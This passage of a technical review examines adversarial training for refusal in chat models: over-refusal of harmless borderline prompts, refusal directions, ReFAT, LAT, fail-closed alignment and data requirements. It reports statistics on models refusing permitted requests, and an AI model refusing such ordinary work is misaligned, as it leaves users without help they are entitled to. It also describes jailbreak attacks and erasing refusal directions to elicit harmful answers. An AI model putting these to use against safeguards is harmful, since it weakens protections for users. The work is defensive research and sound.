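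Four experiments show how favourable it is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, though none of them perturbs activations during training. Gupta and colleagues alternated jailbreak prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse manipulative political requests but answer other political questions, and added pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from a defence that pushes the activations for harmful content away from their original values, and added borderline prompts from OR-Bench with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues replaced their 22,000 generic harmless examples with 248 made from the edited harmful prompts.

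A simple calculation shows what to expect if the added data merely moved a threshold. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the shares of borderline prompts refused before and after the change, and $m_0$ the share of harmful prompts answered before it. With normal distributions of equal spread, the share of harmful prompts answered afterwards would be

$$m_1=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(m_0)+\Phi^{-1}(r_0)-\Phi^{-1}(r_1)\big)$$

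All figures in the table are percentages. For Gupta and colleagues, they refer to training on the hardest prompts.

| Experiment | Borderline prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Expected from a threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 83.8 → 49.0 | 2.1 → 5.1 | 15 |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 90.0 → 66.2 | 1.1 → 3.4 | 8 |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 32.9 → 4.2 | 8.1 → 12.3 | 46 |
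| Lu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 23.6 → 14.0 | 16.5 → 15.0 | 27 |
| Xue and colleagues, uncensored Llama 3 | 99.9 → 59.2 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 70 |

In every row, far fewer harmful requests got through than would be expected from a threshold shift alone. The assumption of normal distributions is crude, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that the models got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which corresponds to finding a second dimension in the example.

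Compliance didn't fully recover, however. Before training, Gupta and colleagues' Llama 3 8B refused 22.4% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, less than half its rate after training with the added data. Also before training, Lu and colleagues' model refused 6.8% of XSTest prompts, and Xue and colleagues' model refused 16.8% of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

The benefit also depends on where the added prompts come from. Lu and colleagues took their borderline prompts from OR-Bench. On Qwen2.5 7B, adding these prompts reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 34.0% to 6.3%, but refusals on OKTest, a hand-written set, rose slightly from 26.0% to 28.3%. Adding more borderline prompts also generally made attacks more successful. Lu and colleagues then added a loss that pushes apart the activations for refusals and for helpful answers to borderline prompts. This reduced OKTest refusals to 16.7%, below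 the original model's 19.3%, while attack success changed little.

There is less evidence on latent adversarial training itself, and the results conflict. Yu and colleagues included 150 XSTest prompts in ReFAT's training data, and Llama 3 8B then answered 97.6% of the 100 held-out prompts. These came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the doubts above about scoring apply here too. Yi and colleagues added 128 OR-Bench prompts to the training data for their latent method, but their Llama 3 8B still refused 52.3% of the OR-Bench test prompts.

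They reduced refusals by shifting the activations of borderline prompts towards those of harmless ones when the model is in use. The refusal rate fell to 36.2% in this comparison, though their main results give 26.2% for what should be the same model. On Mistral 7B, the shift cut refusals from 83.1% to 45.0% but raised the adaptive attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

Neither team trained the same model with and without the borderline prompts, so it is unclear how much of ReFAT's high compliance is due to those prompts. A developer could find out by running the same training twice, once with the prompts and once without, and testing both models on borderline prompts from a different source.

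## Checking which internal features the training discards

Some models also got worse at reasoning, which a shifted refusal threshold can't explain. Another explanation, from vision research, is that adversarial training makes a network discard features that helped it find the right answer. If that also happens in a chat model, the model could get worse at tasks unrelated to refusal.

### Useful features that are easy to attack

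Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

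$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean inputs, but an adversary can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task are an example. Ordinary training encourages a network to use every useful feature, robust or not.

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a new label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that label. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

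With randomly chosen new labels, the network got 63.3% of the normal images right. In a second version, each class was always relabeled as the same other class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of normal images.

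In another experiment, they tried to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they started from a randomly chosen image and altered it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. They built a control dataset the same way from an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, in percent. The attacks are limited in Euclidean length.

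| Training | Clean | Attacked, radius 0.25 | Attacked, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on the dataset from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on the dataset from the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robust network's features thus produced a fairly robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works by preventing a network from relying on non-robust features, and that it can lower accuracy because those features are useful.

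The drop in accuracy depends on what the non-robust features add to the robust ones. The non-robust features alone were enough for 43.7% accuracy, but adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 4.4 points, presumably because the robust features carry much of the same information. The drop can even be zero, as on a dataset Ilyas and colleagues describe, where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

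### Objections to the feature explanation

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He changed the attack so that it fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. The resulting examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with the new examples, the network trained on them classified 2.5% of normal images correctly, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks. The perturbations had exploited quirks of one network, or "bugs", and fixing a bug need not reduce accuracy.

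Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their argument requires only that some do. Nakkiran also calls their definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has such features by that definition. The team concedes that the framework is imprecise and leaves a better definition to future research.

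*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raises a second objection, that the perturbations in the randomly labelled dataset might also carry faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images after training on that dataset, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the dataset with fixed relabelling. The 43.7% result, which comes from the fixed relabelling, is therefore the safer evidence. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the second dataset partly for this reason.

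In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are outside classification. They trained networks on the same kinds of datasets, both with ordinary labels and with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave as little as 31% of the accuracy that normal images gave with the same method, while robust features always gave at least 79%. Chat models learn most of what they know by predicting the next token, which doesn't need labels either. Li and colleagues tested only images, but if the result carries over to text, chat models' general knowledge should depend less on non-robust features than an image classifier's does.

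In the most recent work, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of weakness by checking whether an attack on one network also changed the predictions of four others with different random starting weights. Small attacks often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly changed features that the networks shared. Adversarial training protected against both. They also found that the "robust" dataset still contains non-robust features. In their replication, a network trained on that dataset got only 2.0% of images right under a strong attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

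This weakens the link between robustness and lost accuracy, because only protection gained by discarding useful features should lower accuracy. The same check would be harder to run on a chat model, because fine-tuned versions of one model share its pretrained weights and therefore its quirks. A perturbation that works on all of them could still be exploiting a bug.

### Which features of refusal are robust?

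For refusal, the label is whether a prompt is harmful, and the features are functions of the activations $h$ at some layer. The simplest kind of feature is the position of $h$ along a direction $w$ of length one. Suppose that both classes are equally common and that an adversary can move the activations of harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, by up to $\epsilon$. If $r$ is the refusal direction at its full length and $s$ is the standard deviation of $w^\top h$ over all prompts, then

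$$\text{clean usefulness}=\frac{w^\top r}{2s},\qquad \text{robust usefulness}=\frac{w^\top r-\epsilon}{2s}$$

The feature is robust only if $\epsilon<w^\top r$. The value of $w^\top r$ is largest when $w$ points along the refusal direction, where it equals $\|r\|$. So the refusal direction withstands a larger radius than any other linear feature, and once $\epsilon$ reaches $\|r\|$, no linear feature at that layer is robust. ReFAT shifts activations by exactly this length, so a model can't meet its training objective using only linear features at the perturbed layers.

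Jailbreaks can still move activations far enough, because an attacker can change the text of a prompt without limit. Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks shifted activations against the refusal direction in all three models they tested and in all but the earliest layers. Undoing this shift largely disabled the attacks and didn't make the answers noticeably worse.

After ReFAT, the models depended much less on this direction. When Yu and colleagues removed it, the original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests and the ReFAT version to 10.4%. ReFAT lowered the rate from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B. MMLU scores dropped by 0.7 points on Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 on Gemma. The models had learned to refuse without their most robust linear feature, with almost no loss of knowledge. The LAT version of Llama 3 8B still gave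 harmful answers to 45.0% of requests under the same attack, so LAT had barely reduced the model's dependence on the direction.

A single refusal direction doesn't cover every case. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked after ReFAT led the model to answer in Italian or in slang, but Yu and colleagues computed the direction from standard English instructions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that even five directions together don't fully capture refusal in general contexts, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

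### Latent adversarial training can concentrate refusal

Abbas and colleagues found that the two leading components of the difference between harmful and harmless activations in Llama 2 7B explained much more of the variance after LAT. The second component's share rose from 5% to 20%, while the first's rose from 49% to 54%. If LAT made a model give up the features that attacks exploit, one would expect something closer to the opposite, with refusal depending less on any single direction afterwards.

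They also computed a refusal direction from each version of the model, erased it, and counted refusals on 520 harmful prompts. With its own direction erased, the LAT version refused 16.9% of the prompts, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for a version with embedding-space training. The LAT version was somewhat more resistant to erasing directions taken from the other two versions, but erasing its own direction reduced refusals the most in all three.

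The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% could be chance, so it's uncertain whether LAT made the model weaker against its own refusal direction. There is no sign that refusal became harder to erase. LAT may have strengthened the existing features, because a model can withstand perturbations of a fixed radius by increasing the distance between the classes. Comparing the length of the refusal direction before and after training, relative to the size of the activations, would test this. Training perturbed only layer 4 in this experiment, so perturbing several layers, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, could have a different effect.

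### Training refusal to use several directions

Coalson and Hong deliberately spread refusal over several directions. Their method, fail-closed alignment, first finds a direction that controls refusal and then trains the model to refuse while that direction is missing. It then finds the direction that the model uses now, removes both, and trains again, for ten rounds in total. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the perturbation on harmful prompts is

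$$h'=h-Q_kQ_k^\top h$$

at every layer and token. The retain loss is a KL penalty.

They compared this with other defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. DeepRefusal resembles ReFAT but erases the refusal direction at random layers and tokens. Augmented refusal training teaches the model to refuse even after the start of a harmful answer. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the published results. MT-Bench is graded out of 10, and all other columns are percentages.

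| Training | Attack success | XSTest prompts answered | Ordinary instructions answered | Accuracy on six benchmarks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 92.4 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 6.6 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1 | 58.8 | 96.8 | 55.4 | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 46.4 | 94.7 | 62.7 | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.1 | 61.2 | 94.0 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 59.6 | 94.2 | 62.8 | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 79.6 | 97.5 | 62.9 | 6.3 |

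LAT and fail-closed alignment are about equally robust here, since the difference in their attack success rates narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.051). Fail-closed alignment lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 for LAT, and caused less than half as much over-refusal on XSTest.

Part of the XSTest advantage probably comes from the training data. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 XSTest prompts and tested on 50 others, and they used the released LAT models where available. On Llama 3 8B, the LAT version answered 60% of their XSTest prompts, between the 44% and 98% that other teams reported.

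Erasing all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. In a version trained by removing only the latest direction in each round, erasing all ten raised the rate from 0% to 97%. The full method had given the model several independent ways of refusing. The later ways of refusing may not be linear, because directions six to ten were hardly active on harmful prompts.

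This is a different route to robustness from the one Ilyas and colleagues describe. The model gained features for refusing, but the training did not require it to delete the old features, which it could still use on harmless prompts.

### Why a chat model can keep the features

When an image classifier is trained from scratch, classification is its only task, so nothing else in training rewards learning a feature that is too risky to use for classification. A chat model already has its features before adversarial training, and the training attacks it only on harmful prompts. It can therefore stop using a feature to decide whether to refuse but keep using it for translation or arithmetic. So the accuracy loss seen in vision models shouldn't automatically carry over to chat models.

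An experiment by Coalson and Hong on Gemma 2 2B supports this. With no retain loss, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless requests, but its benchmark accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 61.2% before training. With the strongest retain loss they tried, it answered 94.5% of harmless requests, and its accuracy was 60.5%. So the retain loss was essential for preventing over-refusal but made little difference to accuracy. Coalson and Hong didn't report MT-Bench scores for these variants, so damage to longer answers could have gone unnoticed.

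Capability would still suffer if two things were true: an ordinary task uses the same direction as refusal, and training changes what the activations along that direction represent, instead of only changing how the model uses them to refuse. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a task depends on $u^\top h$, where $u$ has length one, and that the activations vary equally in all directions. Erasing the refusal direction then removes this share of the variance that the task relies on:

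$$\cos^2\theta=\frac{(u^\top r)^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

Erasing one direction removes a share of another direction's squared length equal to the squared cosine between them. For two unrelated directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the expected share is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. The share is 9% at a cosine of 0.3 and 49% at a cosine of 0.7. Erasing one direction should therefore be harmless unless the task specifically depends on it.

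### How much refusal shares with other tasks

The most direct evidence comes from erasing the refusal direction and testing the model on harmless tasks. Arditi and colleagues reported minimal effects on other capabilities in ordinary chat models. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found larger effects in four reasoning models. Erasing the direction typically lowered their scores on tests of difficult maths, science and general reasoning by 5% to 30% of the original value, with two exceptions. The direction came from the models' written reasoning and had little similarity to the one at the end of the prompt. Reasoning models may therefore lose more capability, particularly if training perturbs the reasoning as well as the prompt.

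Some of this damage may come from the erasing itself. In early tests, Yu and colleagues saw a marked loss of performance when they set the refusal direction to zero, possibly because this created activations that the model does not normally encounter, so they instead set it to its average value on harmless prompts.

How the direction is found also matters. Coalson and Hong normally search for it with gradients. When they used the difference between average activations instead, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy after training was 5.1% lower, while its compliance with harmless requests hardly changed. They suggest that the averaged directions overlap with harmless concepts, which the training then disrupts. ReFAT also uses averaged directions but lost almost no MMLU accuracy, so the overlap probably depends on the model, the number of directions, or both.

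In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues strengthened refusal instead of erasing it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They picked one feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, and held it at a high value. Refusals of harmful prompts in one test rose from 58% to 91%, but accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.6% on MMLU and from 82.5% to 70.0% on GSM8K. The model refused none of the benchmark questions, so its answers must have got worse. However, holding a feature at a high value on every prompt is much cruder than training, which can change refusal on harmful prompts alone.

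Evidence from neurons and weights also suggests some overlap between safety and helpfulness. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) finds that many of the same neurons matter for both, but the two need different activation patterns. In three comparisons, copying the shared neurons' activations from a safety-trained model into a helpfulness-trained one lowered the harm score by 8 to 13 points and the helpfulness score by 1 to 4.

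In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined how safety training had changed the weights of five models. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, and removed the part of the new weight changes that lay along the main directions of the earlier changes. This reduced harmfulness, but it also lowered maths scores, and by more than removing random directions did.

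They also report that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping regions of the model. A refusal direction can still exist despite this overlap. In the Gaussian example, both classes vary along the same directions, but their means differ, so a linear rule can tell them apart.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), however, reports that safety-related directions become easy to distinguish after a sparse autoencoder decomposes the activations. Refusal could therefore share directions with other tasks in the raw activations and still have its own features. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that refusal directions that point different ways use many of the same autoencoder features, so a low cosine between two directions doesn't prove that they are independent.

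A developer can measure the overlap for a particular model before any adversarial training. They run ordinary tasks with the component along the refusal direction fixed at its average on harmless prompts, then repeat this with other directions along which the activations vary by a similar amount. If fixing the refusal direction does no more damage than fixing the others, losing it is unlikely to explain a later drop in capability. If it does more, the extra damage is a rough upper estimate of how much training could reduce capability through that direction, because the retain loss gives the model a chance to compensate. For a reasoning model, the test should also cover directions taken from its written reasoning.

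## Checking whether there is enough training data

A model may also lose accuracy in adversarial training because it sees too few examples. More data could then restore the accuracy, which wouldn't work if robustness and accuracy inherently conflicted. In vision research, a shortage of data can leave a classifier accurate on clean inputs but easy to attack. A separate effect is that it can make adversarial training increase the error on clean inputs.

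### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyse a model with two normally distributed classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input consists of $d$ numbers:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|=\sqrt d$$

The learner has to estimate $\theta^*$ from $n$ labelled examples. It can average the vectors $y_ix_i$ to get an estimate $\hat w$, then predict the sign of $\hat w^\top x$. If $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single example is enough to reach 1% clean error.

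Now let an adversary change each of the $d$ numbers by up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4. Except at very small radii, the number of examples that robust classification requires lies between two bounds:

$$c_1\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

With as many training examples as the upper bound, averaging gives a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than the lower bound, every learning algorithm has a robust error of about one half when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$. At a fixed radius, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

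In the proof of the lower bound, a learner that has seen $n$ examples knows only that a new positive example follows a normal distribution around some estimate $\bar z$, and a new negative example follows one around $-\bar z$. If no entry of $\bar z$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time. With noisy data, the entries of $\bar z$ have a typical size of only $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, which stays below $\epsilon$ until $n$ reaches about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, this threshold is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. The bound also includes a logarithm because even the largest of the $d$ entries has to stay below $\epsilon$.

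Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, and the square root of 4,096 is 64. The bounds also contain $\epsilon^2$ and unknown constants, so robustness doesn't necessarily take 64 times as many examples. The table gives the typical error in percent for one case, where every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1 and $\sigma=5$. Schmidt and colleagues cover only attacks that limit the change to each number separately, so the last column adds an attack of limited Euclidean length, as in latent adversarial training.

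| Examples averaged | Clean | Each number changed by up to 0.25 | Euclidean length up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 51.7 | 30.5 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 17.6 | 6.9 |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

A classifier that knew $\theta^*$ would make almost no errors in any column, so the failures come entirely from lack of data. With one example, $\hat w$ has a length of about 326, but its signal component has a length of only 64. The rest is noise, which mostly cancels out on clean inputs but gives the adversary thousands of directions to push in that carry no signal. Five examples remove enough of this noise, and five is close to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$, which is 4 here. The lower bound is uninformative at this width because, with these numbers, it only rules out learning from about a tenth of an example.

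The gap would shrink further if the classes differed in only a few directions and those directions were identified in advance. If the learner kept 100 directions and ignored the rest, the noise in a single example would have a length of 50, and a classifier trained on one example would withstand the Euclidean attack. In the formula, 64 would become $\sqrt{100}=10$. A pretrained chat model may already encode much of this information, since two directions explained over half of the variance between harmful and harmless activations in Abbas and colleagues' experiment. If the learner has to find the directions from the same few examples, the gap would shrink less.

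The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second model in which every feature is +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any attack smaller than 1, so one training example is enough for robustness as well as ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers without the rounding still need many examples to be robust. A rounding layer also helped on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but not on CIFAR-10. Activations take continuous values, so there is no obvious way to remove an attack by rounding.

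Yu and colleagues trained ReFAT on about 5,000 harmful prompts, far more than this theoretical model would require. But the theoretical model assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and training on thousands of English requests may do little to help a language model recognise a translated one. The theorem also covers only robustness, so a developer with this kind of data shortage would see successful attacks, not lower benchmark scores.

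### How correct examples can raise the clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how a shortage of data can hurt clean performance. In the paper's setting, one linear rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and every perturbed training example has the correct label, but adversarial training can still make the learner worse on clean inputs.

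In one case of their three-feature example, the true rule is $y=x_1+x_3$, so the second feature is irrelevant. The training set contains a single input, $(0,0,1)$, with the label 1. Many rules fit this input, and the learner picks the one whose coefficient vector has the smallest Euclidean length. That rule has coefficients $(0,0,1)$, so it uses only the third feature.

Adversarial training adds a perturbed version of the input, $(1,1,0)$, whose correct label is also 1. The smallest rule that fits both inputs is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The learner has split the credit between the first two features, although only the first deserves it. If the features have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$, the expected squared error of a rule $\theta$ is

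$$\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=9$, the error rises from 1 before adversarial training to $\tfrac14(1+9)=2.5$ afterwards. For general coefficients with $\theta_1^*+\theta_2^*>0$, the extra input does harm exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^*-3\theta_2^*)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1^*-\theta_2^*)$$

In this case the condition is $9>3$. The irrelevant feature varies so much that even a moderate coefficient on it causes large errors.

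Adding one more ordinary example, the input $(0,1,0)$ with the label 0, would reverse the result. The adversarially trained learner would then find the true rule, while the ordinary learner would still have an error of 1. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that a single extra input does no harm if it is an eigenvector of the feature covariance. This condition resembles the one under which the Gaussian classes have no conflict, although the loss here has a different cause.

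Fine-tuning a chat model also tends to find solutions close to the starting model, so refusal training could have a similar effect. If harmful training prompts often contain a harmless feature, such as a chemical term or a role-playing format, the model may learn to refuse partly because of that feature. This is an analogy, since the proof covers only linear rules.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they added labelled images. But they also describe concurrent work by Min and colleagues in which, with a weak adversary, the gap grows and then shrinks as data is added, and with a strong adversary, it persists even with unlimited data. The trend across a few runs on small datasets could therefore be misleading.

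### Using the original model's own answers

Robust self-training is a way to get more data without more labelling. A developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of new inputs. A second model then undergoes adversarial training on both sets. In the linear case, the method considers only rules that fit the labelled data and don't change their output under perturbations. From these, it picks the one that agrees best with the ordinary rule on unlabelled inputs:

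$$\min_\theta\;(\theta-\theta_{\text{ordinary}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ordinary}})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. In the example, the ordinary rule is $(0,0,1)$, and the allowed rules have $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$ and $\theta_3=1$. Minimising $\theta_1^2+9\theta_2^2$ gives $(0.9,\,0.1,\,1)$. Its error is 0.1, well below both the 2.5 of adversarial training and the 1 of the ordinary rule.

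Raghunathan and colleagues prove that with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method's clean error is never higher than the ordinary rule's, and its robust error equals its clean error. A rule's clean error is its distance from the true rule, where $\Sigma$ defines the distance. The true rule is itself one of the allowed rules, and moving from the ordinary rule to the nearest allowed one can't increase the distance to the true rule.

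On CIFAR-10, self-training reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The lower three rows of the table use the same 500,000 unlabelled images, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Stability under attack only | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |

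The loss in clean accuracy relative to ordinary training shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4. Ordinary self-training is a fairer baseline because it used the same extra images, and against it the loss is 4.6 points.

The unlabelled images came from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), which had used self-training mainly to increase robustness. The Gaussian model gives an idea of why self-training works. With one labelled example, the learner classifies over 99% of clean inputs correctly, so it can label many more inputs itself and average them to remove the noise. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that in a simple setting of this kind, unlabelled examples are as good as labelled ones up to a constant factor. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same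 number of labelled images.

### How far more data has taken image classifiers

A small dataset also limits how long adversarial training can usefully run. Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020) named this problem robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In one of their runs on images, the error under attack rose from 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate to 51.4% at the end, although the training loss kept falling. Stopping training early to avoid this became standard practice.

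*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) largely removed the problem on CIFAR-10 with images generated by a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. The table shows the best accuracy in percent for one network design as more generated images were added, with training length held fixed. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

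| Generated images | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 54.4 |
| 200,000 | 89.7 | 59.9 |
| 500,000 | 90.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 91.1 | 63.4 |
| 50 million | 91.2 | 64.5 |

Without generated images, accuracy under attack fell by nine points between the best epoch and the last, and clean accuracy fell by two. With 500,000 or more generated images, neither accuracy changed much between those epochs. Accuracy also levelled off at about 500,000 images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limited size of the network. A larger network trained with 50 million generated images reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% accuracy under attack.

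The generator learned from the same 50,000 training images as the classifier, so it added no new information. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including one that first trains a generator, so these gains can't come from overcoming such a bound. Earlier training methods must have made poor use of their data.

By 2026, the loss of clean accuracy in image models was much smaller but still there. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, the best model has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it using 300 million generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. A smaller, ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead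 of ten, the top RobustBench model reaches only 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% under attack.

In Bunzel's comparison, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 for attacks that limit each pixel separately, but these averages include many older models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) builds on Wang and colleagues' recipe and improves both clean and attacked accuracy by also training the classifier to match the generator's internal features.

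More data probably won't make these classifiers perfectly robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored around 90% on attacked images, because about one image in ten no longer matched its original label. At that point the limit is that the attack is strong enough to change the right answer, not that the classifier lacks data. The same problem is behind excessive invariance.

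### More harmful prompts for a language model

The closest language-model counterpart is an experiment by Hu and colleagues with DAT, their version of CAT that trains on generated prompts. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer. They then kept the prompts that worked best against the target model.

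Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama 3 8B from 54% to 22%. Compliance on XSTest stayed at around 40%, compared with 66% for the unmodified model. In the main results, a model also trained on 16 prompts per behaviour has an attack success rate of 32% and XSTest compliance of 46%, so small differences between runs mean little. The drop from 54% to 22% is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

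The test attack generates its prompts with a diffusion model, as was done for the training data, so this test favours the method. GCG attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the model trained on generated prompts and 4% of the time against ordinary CAT. For PAIR, the rates were 8% and 13%. The extra prompts clearly improved coverage of one kind of natural-sounding request, but there is less evidence that they improved robustness in general.

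The relevance of the prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. Image quality matters too. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was almost six points lower with a million poor images, from a generator that took too few steps, than with a million good ones.

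Hu and colleagues support their approach with a bound. Let $R_{\text{true}}$ be the average loss under attack over the prompts that lead to harmful answers in real language, and $R_{\text{gen}}$ the same average over prompts from the generator. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$|R_{\text{true}}-R_{\text{gen}}|\le 2M\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for a given harmful answer, averaged over answers. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

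The bound applies to unlimited samples from the generator, although Hu and colleagues present it as closing the gap between empirical and true robust risk. It doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so it can't predict the improvement from 1 to 16. It may also be very loose. No two losses can differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is useful only if $\eta$ is well below 1, but two distributions over whole prompts can easily be far apart even when their prompts look alike. Since the loss covers only harmful prompts, the bound doesn't limit over-refusal.

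### What the flat compliance means

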